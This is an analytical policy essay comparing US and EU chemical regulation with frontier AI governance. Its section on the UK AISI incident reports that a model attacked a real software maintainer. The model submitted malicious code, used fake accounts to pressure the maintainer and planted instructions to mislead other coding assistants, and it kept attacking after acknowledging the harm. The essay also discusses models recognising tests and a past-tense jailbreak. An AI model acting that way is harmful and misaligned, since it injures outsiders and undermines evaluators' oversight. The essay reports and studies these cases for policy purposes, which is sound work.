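Freedhoff mainly blames a lack of resources. The part of EPA that administers TSCA had roughly 360 staff at the end of the Biden administration and about 40 fewer by March 2026. The wider chemicals and pesticides office had lost eight of its sixteen division directors, and about a third of the lawyers who support its work had left.

Delays also cost EPA money. Evaluations of existing chemicals are its largest source of fees, but it can't charge for an evaluation until it has published the final scope. In March 2026, five final scopes were nine months overdue.

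Engler disagrees that resources are the problem, at least for new chemicals. He says EPA's output did not change substantially after Congress increased its budget in 2023. His table only partly supports this. EPA made 96 decisions on new chemicals in 2022, 101 in 2023, 144 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. The rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025, when many staff left, fit Freedhoff's explanation at least as well.

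EPA's staffing is difficult to compare with Europe's because many organisations share the work there. National governments prepared 22 of the 36 restriction proposals that ECHA's committees handled between 2010 and 2020, and they carry out the inspections. ECHA's staff are therefore only part of the workforce that runs REACH.

### What the rules cost and what they prevent

Before the EU adopted REACH, the European Commission estimated that the law would cost €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion to implement over 11 to 15 years and bring health benefits worth around €50 billion over a longer period. Nobody can say with confidence whether the benefit estimate was right, because many cancers appear decades after exposure and we don't know how many people would have fallen ill without REACH.

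Comparing cancer rates in the United States and the EU can't isolate the effect of chemical regulation, because Americans and Europeans also differ in their diets, jobs, medical care and pollution laws, and any of these could affect cancer rates more. Researchers have also studied the costs of regulation more than the benefits, so *REACH-Weiterentwicklung* (2021), a review of the evidence for the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), focused on gaps in how the benefits are measured.

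The figures for individual restrictions are better. ECHA estimated that 33 restrictions that it or national governments had proposed since 2010 cost a total of €1.7 billion a year, mostly for switching to other substances or technologies. The median restriction cost €6 million a year, but the most expensive cost up to €955 million, more than half of the total.

ECHA could estimate the monetary value of the health benefits for 12 of the restrictions. The benefits were worth about €2.1 billion a year, from fewer cases of cancer, allergy, asthma and disorders of sexual development, against costs of €0.5 billion. ECHA concluded that the benefits of restrictions are at least four times their costs.

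That is too strong a conclusion to draw from 12 cases. Their combined cost is less than €955 million, so they can't include the most expensive restriction. Most of the remaining €1.2 billion a year pays for keeping 95,000 tonnes of pollutants out of the environment, at about €12 per kilogram. That may well be a good price for a chemical that lasts for centuries, but ECHA did not estimate what the reduction was worth. Even if the reduction were worth nothing, the combined benefits of all the restrictions (€2.1 billion) would still exceed their costs (€1.7 billion).

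ECHA's totals are also forecasts. ECHA took them from the documents behind each proposal and from its committees' opinions, and some of the restrictions were not yet law. It tried to be cautious, for example by using the highest cost estimate for a restriction on microplastics. EPA's estimates for its 1989 asbestos ban were forecasts too, and the Fifth Circuit found serious faults in them after industry challenged the rule, but ECHA's totals have not faced a similar challenge.

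REACH does not seem to have visibly damaged the European chemical industry as a whole. Sales were €524 billion in 2007 and €519 billion in 2015. Employment fell from 1.37 million in 2003 to 1.16 million in 2013, but it fell faster in the first half of that period, when REACH had barely started. The Commission found no study that linked REACH to changes in employment or growth. REACH could still have had smaller effects. Companies told the Commission that they had withdrawn some products because the safety data would cost more than the products earned.

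### New chemicals in the United States

In January 2026 EPA had 446 new chemicals under review. Of these, 409 had been waiting longer than the standard 90 days and 307 for more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *New Chemicals Analysis*. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), which also covers other kinds of submission, puts the backlog at 571 on 1 June, only 13 fewer than in January.

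Companies now submit far fewer new chemicals to EPA. Engler told the Senate that the agency usually received at least 600 premanufacture notices a year before 2016, but only 156 in fiscal year 2025. The number of new chemicals that companies started to make or import fell from 364 in 2015 to 42 in 2025.

Engler blames both the delays and the restrictions that usually follow them. One client waited several years and went into liquidation while EPA was still reviewing its chemical. Others get their chemical approved, but customers don't want it because a restriction makes it look dangerous and brings record-keeping duties and a risk of fines. Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Deride ‘Burdensome’ EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026) reports that Republicans at the hearing shared industry's complaints about the law, while Democrats worried about EPA's lack of staff.

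The fall is so large that the 2016 amendments very probably caused some of it, but they can't have caused all of it. GAO's figures imply that companies filed about 750 premanufacture notices a year in the mid-2000s, so the number was already falling before Congress changed the law. EPA has also raised its fees, and chemical production has grown faster in Asia than in the United States.

Some of the decline may also result from checking chemicals properly. Before 2016, EPA formally assessed the risks of only about 20% of new chemicals, according to Freedhoff. It let some of the others through because it was confident they were safe, and others because the 90 days ran out before it knew enough to act. A stricter review should stop some harmful chemicals, but the number of new chemicals reaching the market fell by nearly 90%, so many useful ones must have been kept out too.

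The Senate's 2026 draft bill aimed to speed up these reviews. Freedhoff supported that aim but objected to a clause requiring EPA to show that a new chemical was "more likely than not" to present an unreasonable risk. EPA would often need more data to make that finding, but might not be able to request the data until it had made the finding. A similar circular requirement meant that companies had to do almost no testing of existing chemicals before 2016.

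### New chemicals in Europe

Companies registered almost 1,500 new substances in roughly the first nine years of REACH, or about 165 a year, and the annual number rose over time. That average is lower than the US figure before 2016 but far higher than the US figure for 2025. The EU and US counts are only roughly comparable, because REACH leaves out substances below one tonne a year and TSCA has different exemptions.

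The Commission concluded that innovation was certainly taking place but that small companies could do more. Businesses were more critical, and some complained that they had moved research staff and money into compliance. Others had started looking for replacements for hazardous substances, which is also innovation, though they might not have chosen that kind. Nobody knows how many new substances would have appeared without REACH, so the rise in new substances doesn't prove that the law encouraged them.

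REACH does make a new substance more expensive to bring to market. The Commission's review gives these estimates of the cost of registering one:

| Place | Cost per new substance |
|---|---|
| China | €125,000 |
| Japan | €120,000 |
| Canada | €116,000 |
| European Union | €86,000 |
| South Korea | €50,000 |
| United States | €6,500 |

The American figure is out of date, since EPA now charges a large company $37,000 just to notify it of a significant new use. A company that has to pay for the tests REACH requires will still usually spend more in Europe. Yet according to Engler, some companies have given up on the United States and launched their chemicals elsewhere, "even in the European Union under REACH".

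The difference in waiting time probably explains this. Suppose a new chemical would earn €1 million a year. By the figures in the table, REACH costs the company about €80,000 more than TSCA. But ECHA takes three weeks to check that a file is complete, while EPA may take more than a year, and each year of waiting costs the company €1 million. A predictable duty to supply data can therefore deter innovation less than a cheap application with an uncertain wait. However, ECHA is faster because it hardly looks at the data before the chemical is sold, so some of the risk passes to the public.

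### Replacing one hazard with another

When a regulator bans a chemical, manufacturers look for something that does the same job. A closely related molecule is often the easiest choice because they can keep the same equipment and recipes. But a molecule with a similar structure can be similarly toxic. Regulators call it "regrettable substitution" when a company replaces a banned chemical with a less studied one that turns out to be about as harmful.

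Bisphenol A (BPA) is a well-known example. Paper makers used it to develop the print on till receipts, and it can pass through the skin of people who handle the receipts. It disrupts hormones and harms reproduction. The EU restricted BPA in this kind of paper from January 2020, and many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, a closely related chemical. In January 2023 the EU listed bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern, for the same two reasons. DuPont's move from PFOA to GenX followed the same pattern.

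An estimate of a ban's benefits is too high if it assumes that the substitute is safe. Suppose a banned chemical made ten people ill each year, and its replacement has an even chance of being harmless or making sixteen people ill each year. On average, the replacement will cause eight illnesses a year, so the ban will prevent two a year rather than ten. If the replacement proves harmful, the regulator may need another five years or more to restrict it.

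REACH should make it less common for companies to replace one harmful chemical with another, because they must also file data on the substitute, though very little for the first few tonnes. Regulators can also restrict related chemicals together, as the EU plans to do with PFAS. ECHA cites preventing such replacements, known as regrettable substitution, as a reason for some restrictions.

TSCA can cause the opposite problem by giving customers a reason to keep using an old chemical when a safer one exists. Engler described a biodegradable cleaning ingredient that was less irritating and less toxic to fish than the products it would replace. EPA restricted it because it could still irritate people's eyes. Its older competitors may carry no such restriction, so a cautious customer may stay with them. Engler chose a favourable case, but the same problem arises under any law that is stricter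 with new products than with old ones. EPA could reduce it by considering which existing chemicals a new one would replace.

### How REACH spread to other countries

South Korea has followed REACH most closely. Its law, often called K-REACH, took effect in 2015 and requires manufacturers to register their substances and pass safety information to their customers. China adopted some similar rules but applies them quite differently. Canada asks companies for much of the same information, but its government assesses the risk.

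The data have spread more easily than the rules, because a study of how a solvent affects rats is as useful in Canada as in the EU. The Canadian government treats ECHA's database as a key source for its own assessments, and Australian regulators use it too. ECHA has signed cooperation agreements with agencies in both countries, as well as in Japan and the United States.

Copying the rules can also create extra work. When Britain left the EU, it set up its own version of REACH, and registrations held by British companies stopped being valid in the EU. The companies had to transfer them or file again. In 2024 inspectors found many unregistered substances in imports from Britain, which ECHA thinks may be a result of Brexit.

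The EU promotes REACH abroad, and Botos (2016), in *Industrial Chemical Regulation in the European Union and the United States*, finds that REACH has influenced policy debates in many countries. Botos, Graham and Illés (2019), in *Industrial chemical regulation in the European Union and the United States*, ask whether its influence extended to the 2016 American reform. European pressure may well have helped persuade Congress to act, as Pasquier argues, but Congress didn't adopt the European design. The Commission compares the amended TSCA to Europe's system before REACH.

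REACH also affects countries that haven't copied it. A company that removes a chemical from a product to sell it in Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. This effect is limited because authorisation covers the use of a substance within the EU but not the import of finished goods. A factory in Turkey can plate taps with chromium trioxide and sell them in Germany without the authorisation that a German factory would need. Still, Americans probably get some of the benefit of REACH through safer products and better data, so comparing health in the US and the EU would tend to understate what REACH has achieved.

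## How far the hazards of frontier AI resemble those of chemicals

Several writers on AI policy have looked to chemical regulation for guidance, each for a different purpose. Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) is mainly about how to measure harm. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Bogen thinks something similar is happening with AI. She wants public-interest groups to invest in measurement now, because otherwise the industry will choose the methods by default.

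Bogen's model is a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, known as the Red Book. Its committee divided risk assessment into four steps: identifying the hazard, working out how harm varies with dose, estimating people's exposure, and combining the results. The committee wanted agencies to keep this work separate from the decision about what to do, so that policy goals don't shape the science and officials can't pass off a political choice as a scientific one.

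Dionne's 2025 case study for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, examines nanotechnology, which works with materials at a very small scale. A tiny particle can react differently from a larger piece of the same substance, partly because it has more surface for its weight. In this respect nanomaterials resemble AI more closely than ordinary chemicals do, since a regulator can't predict how a nanomaterial will behave just by knowing what it is made of.

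*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines AI systems that a company uses internally and hasn't released. It looks for rules that apply during research in industries ranging from nuclear reactors to medical devices. It gives most attention to dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because these most resemble AI in how quickly and widely harm can spread and how hard it is to undo.

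Bogen observes that people who choose an analogy for AI are usually also arguing about who should control it. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons favours arms control and a small circle of experts, and comparing it to electricity favours investment and light rules. Comparing it to chemicals favours testing and disclosure, so there is good reason to check how well the comparison fits.

### Where the hazards are alike

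AI developers, like chemical companies, know more about their products than regulators do. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on the risks of using AI to automate its own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then saw a private version and other internal data. Its researchers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), they also judged that the public report understated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

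Anthropic was far more open than DuPont, since it invited METR in. But it kept the right to redact what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from a companion report. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Chemical companies also have trade secrets, but competitors can rarely use a study of liver damage in rats to make a better product, whereas evidence about what an AI model can do often reveals something about how to build one.

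Some harms from AI can also appear late. Bogen's example is a system that ranks job candidates and consistently places some of them lower. Suppose it cuts one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. No applicant could notice, but over a million applications the group would lose 10,000 interviews. Similarly, when a carcinogen slightly raises everyone's risk, statisticians can count the extra cases but nobody can say which patients they are. Victims of a cyberattack, by contrast, usually find out within days or months, though the damage may already be done by then.

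Third, AI and chemicals are both hard to withdraw once they are widely used. Bogen cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compared AI to asbestos as something useful, hidden everywhere and hard to clean up. How hard an AI model is to withdraw depends largely on how the developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in minutes, while nobody can remove PFAS from groundwater that quickly, but the shutdown would disrupt hospitals and banks that had come to rely on the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may have a copy and the developer cannot recall it.

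### Where they differ

Benzene has the same properties in every bottle, but a model's properties can change when a developer retrains it, changes its instructions or connects it to new tools. A model that can only answer questions might describe a cyberattack, but might carry one out if given internet access and the ability to run programs. Bogen concedes that this is a weakness of the analogy, since even minor changes can alter how safe a model is. Users can also change a model's behaviour without altering the model itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

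AI also has no settled equivalent of tonnage, which REACH uses as a rough measure of exposure. The most common candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, which some laws already use. But compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is closer to hazard than exposure. It also becomes a less accurate guide as methods improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and improvements in method. Suppose a law covers models that take at least 100 units of compute, and methods improve fourfold each year. A developer could reach the same capability with 25 units after one year and about six after two, and the law would cover neither model. The number of users would be a better measure of exposure, but a single skilled attacker may do more harm than a million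 ordinary users.

An AI model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios. In one, a model that covertly pursues its own goals helps to build its successors. In the other, AI research that outsiders can't see gives a company enough power to threaten democratic institutions. Chemical law partly covers this stage, because companies must notify EPA before they manufacture a new chemical. However, TSCA exempts small quantities made only for research, provided the company warns the staff involved of any health risk it has reason to suspect. That makes sense for a few grams in a laboratory, where few people can be exposed. The same exemption for AI would leave out some of the most capable models, which may already be writing much of their developers' software.

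Chemical regulators mostly deal with accidents and side effects, while some of the worst fears about AI involve people who intend harm. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 10,000 attempts. Someone who makes a single dangerous request by accident will almost certainly get a refusal. An attacker who tries 10,000 different wordings, each with the same chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The average failure rate would be a reasonable summary of the risk from a solvent, but it is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

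The small number of developers is the only difference from chemicals that makes a regulator's job easier. ECHA has to oversee thousands of substances, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks. At that rate, one such team could assess four or five companies a year, if they all cooperated.

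### What evaluations can't yet do

A comprehensive regime for AI would need an equivalent of the toxicology tests in a REACH file. Evaluations are the obvious candidate, but they share one of toxicology's oldest problems, which is that small tests can miss rare harms. If a chemical causes cancer in one person in 10,000 at ordinary exposures, a study of 50 rats at the same exposure will almost certainly find nothing. Toxicologists therefore give the rats much larger doses and use the results to estimate the effect of a small dose. The estimate depends on whether they assume that harm falls in proportion to the dose or disappears below some threshold. Bogen notes that this choice can change the result by orders of magnitude.

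AI evaluators do something similar when they switch off a model's safeguards and give it every opportunity to misbehave. But they have no dose to measure and no agreed way to predict ordinary behaviour from behaviour under those conditions, and many don't try. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 standard safety tests, found that 79% measured safety as a pass/fail rate and ignored how severe each failure was. ECHA would be unlikely to accept a toxicology study that counted a skin rash and a fatal cancer as one failure each.

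Another difference is that AI models, unlike rats, sometimes change their behaviour because they recognise that they are being tested. The best recent evidence of this difficulty comes from a test that went wrong.

### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In a July 2026 security exercise, it asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, deliberately leaving internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 runs were among 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

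In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. In its written reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

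AISI then replayed the incident with simulated tools to investigate why it had happened (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, models work from a summary of their earlier progress. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful.

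After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions, so an evaluator who had only questioned the model would have been falsely reassured. When the researchers added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

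Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked after stating, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. That result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated exercises to test whether models would attack outsiders in other situations. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, for runs in which it did not try, the main reason in its written reasoning.

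| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
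| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom aren't equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so it might well attack if the job were easier or it had better tools. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason, but it and other recent Anthropic models also mentioned that they might be in a test of their behaviour far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

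GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed the targets were real, in which case the 32% figure is too high. But models also mistake real situations for fabricated ones, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that can convince itself that real people are fabricated is dangerous whether or not it would hurt someone it believed to be real.

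Even without these complications, zero attacks in 300 independent runs would still be compatible with a true attack rate of about 1%. At that rate, a model that many people use for this kind of work could carry out a lot of attacks.

### Predicting behaviour in real use

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial check on whether safety evaluations are realistic, by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and in ordinary traffic. If it does so much more often in the evaluations, they are probably unrealistic. Similar rates don't show that the evaluations are realistic, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

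Another approach is to build tests from real use, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Researchers took anonymised conversations between people and earlier models, asked a new model to write the next reply, and checked the replies for bad behaviour. Testers don't have to guess which dangers to test for, and the conversations look real because they come from actual use. The researchers think this method can make risk assessments more realistic when developers use it alongside traditional evaluations.

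This approach is awkward for regulators because the developer owns the best test material, the record of what customers do with a model. The researchers found that public collections of conversations are a useful starting point for outsiders but can't fully replace a company's own records. Old conversations also contain little evidence about uses that don't exist yet, such as spending money through a new tool.

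Evaluations can currently do hazard identification, the first of the Red Book's four steps, fairly well. If a model breaks into a computer in a test, it has that ability. Evaluations are much worse at estimating how often a model will cause harm in use, and worse still at showing that it won't. This weakness matters most for a law that makes developers prove safety, because such a law requires a clean result, which is the kind evaluators can trust least.

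### Years for a rule, months for a model

METR tried to measure how quickly frontier AI is changing at one leading developer in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. On benchmarks, the company had made as much progress in a year as in the previous two.

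Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Results on tasks with clear answers may also overstate progress on messier work. METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. If that is right, a threshold based on compute will go out of date faster than it used to.

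EPA took more than seven years to produce its rule on methylene chloride. If AI progress continued at METR's central estimate, seven years would bring as much progress as fourteen years at the old pace. The lowest figure gives about eight years' worth, and the highest about twenty. These figures measure capability, and danger may grow faster or slower. But anywhere in this range, seven years is far too long to take to regulate a product that its maker replaces within months.

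Evidence about AI can also be gathered faster. An animal study can take years, whereas AISI completed about 3,300 runs of its new exercises and published the investigation within three months of the incident. By then, AISI was testing successors to Mythos 5. However, most of the delay in chemical regulation came from consultation, drafting and litigation, which faster tests wouldn't shorten.

### Which lessons carry over

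The case for requiring companies to produce data before a regulator has shown a risk is at least as strong for AI as for chemicals. If a regulator took as long to order an evaluation as EPA took over its old test rules, hardly anyone would still be using the model when the results arrived. Many REACH files are of poor quality, which suggests that an AI regulator would also need to check what developers submit. There are few enough developers for it to check every file properly, but it would also have to ask whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

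Regulating PFAS as a family prevents companies from escaping a rule by switching to a closely related chemical. Duties on AI developers can cover a family of models for the same reason, since a rule that named only Mythos 5 would have missed Mythos 5.1. But each version needs its own evidence. REACH lets companies use data on one chemical to predict the hazards of a similar one, a practice called read-across, which would be reckless for AI. A developer that used the results for Mythos 5 to predict those for Mythos 5.1 would have been wrong by a factor of 200, and one that used GPT-5.5 to predict GPT-6 Astra would have missed the problem altogether.

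TSCA's significant new use rules would adapt well to products that change. Developers could similarly be required to notify the regulator before giving a model new tools or wider access. For AI, this duty would have to begin with use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting an earlier model, Mythos Preview, work more widely within the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were monitoring the model in use. The Institute concludes that control should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation than on a single test beforehand.

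Finally, someone has to choose what to assume when evidence is missing, as EPA did about workers' use of respirators. An AI regulator will face the same kind of choice when a model behaves perfectly in a test but has recognised that it is being tested. If the law doesn't specify whether that counts as a pass, the developer will probably decide.

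## Where present and proposed AI laws place the burden of proof

In December 2026, a company could release a new frontier model in the European Union, California or New York without prior approval. Some bills in the US Congress would require something close to REACH authorisation. In June the Trump administration, which had promised to deregulate AI, cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. The usual contrast between a precautionary Europe and a reactive America may therefore not hold for AI.

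### Which models the laws cover

REACH sets its thresholds in tonnes, while AI laws mostly set theirs in training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the EU threshold in about twelve days and the two states' threshold in about four months.

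In Europe, a model that reaches the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception. If the developer doesn't substantiate the argument, the Commission rejects it and the extra duties apply. The developer therefore has the burden of proof on whether it must do the testing and reporting, but not on whether it may sell the model.

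The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its abilities and how many businesses and people use it. This will matter more as training methods improve. If they improve fourfold each year, a new model in 2028 could match one at the American threshold today and still fall below both thresholds. The Commission could still designate that model, but California would have to amend its law to cover it, although a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

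The laws also differ on which harms count. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by a Washington think tank, found that the American state laws cover only catastrophes, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped sixty people commit sixty unconnected murders, California's threshold of more than 50 deaths would not be met.

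### What the EU asks of developers

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission. The Act doesn't define how much risk is too much, and it doesn't require outside evaluation.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the leading American developers signed it, though xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets its duties.

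Under the safety chapter, each company writes a framework setting out how much risk it will accept. It tests its models against the framework, goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model at about the time of release. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The Code also requires companies to minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers. This comes close to addressing the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested, but the company still decides when it has done enough.

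The result is much like REACH registration, except that the company also promises not to proceed if its own assessment comes out badly. The promise is useful because the Commission can check whether the company kept it. But REACH's annexes at least specify which tests a company must run, whereas an AI developer largely chooses its own tests and standard of proof.

Suppose tests suggest that a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, but the evaluators disagree about how much it would help. The developer reports the results, describes its safeguards, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and releases the model. Similarly, a chemical company with an ambiguous test result can keep selling the chemical.

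### What the Commission must show

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate a model itself. It can then require the company to correct a breach, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only if the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Act sets no such test for a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU judges would probably not let the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than it needs to demand a risk reduction such as a better filter, because the principle of proportionality requires the Commission to choose the least onerous suitable measure.

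The burden of proof is on the Commission, as it is on the authorities that propose a restriction under REACH. Showing a serious concern takes much less evidence than proving that a model has hurt anyone or will. EU courts have allowed for scientific uncertainty in cases about fuel additives and antibiotics, and they would probably do the same for AI. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so the courts have not had time to settle what counts as a substantiated concern.

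Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. REACH gave companies much longer to register existing chemicals, but those chemicals were still in use when the deadline came. Developers will have retired many of the AI models by then, so for those models the grace period amounts to a permanent exemption. The grace period matters more for models with published weights, since people may go on using copies for years.

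The Act has a larger gap for internal use. It applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research falls largely outside it. Stix and colleagues pointed out that some of the worst risks could arise while models are used internally.

The EU has also postponed the part of the Act that covers AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, credit and education, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The duties on frontier models took effect on time, but the postponed duties include those on software that ranks job applicants, Bogen's example of a source of harm that victims can't see.

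### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have put duties on companies that supply computing power. After the veto, state legislators put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

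Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, or substantially changes an existing one, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk. The report must disclose whether outside evaluators took part, but the developer doesn't have to use any. CSIS found that in July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire them, then removed it before the bill became law.

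The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. California's law goes further than the EU's on this point.

SB 53 gives California no power to block a model. The state's attorney general can sue a company for failing to publish required documents, making misleading statements, concealing an incident or failing to follow its own safety framework, but must prove the violation in court. How dangerous the model is matters only if the company has made commitments that depend on it.

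Suppose two developers each release a model despite finding the same weakness in it. The first had promised in its framework never to release such a model, while the second had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards". California can penalise the first but probably not the second, so a cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less. Wagner described a similar incentive in chemicals, where the companies that test most give their opponents the most evidence to use against them.

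The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, wording close to TSCA's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring outside evaluation.

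| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of any model with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
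| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Older models | Must comply by August 2027 | No release report unless substantially changed | No release report unless substantially changed |

For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, while California's is $1 million, or about ten minutes of turnover. California's fine alone is unlikely to change such a company's decision about a release, though the company might still obey the law to protect its reputation or because it already publishes most of what the law requires.

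Incident reporting requirements are also narrow. FPF notes that the state laws generally define a critical safety incident as one that causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The July 2026 incident at UK AISI would probably not have qualified, because Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer rather than its developer, Anthropic, and the institute found no real-world harm. A regulator that wants warnings before an accident needs reports of near misses like this one.

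California may soon tighten its rules. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the proposals with the legislature from January 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

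### What the federal government did in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration's main policy on AI regulation was to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order in December 2025 had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the administration had also spent months dismissing concerns that AI threatened national security.

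This changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and released it only to selected users. The company reported that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then said the White House was considering an order under which models with serious security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have put the burden of proof on developers, much as REACH authorisation does.

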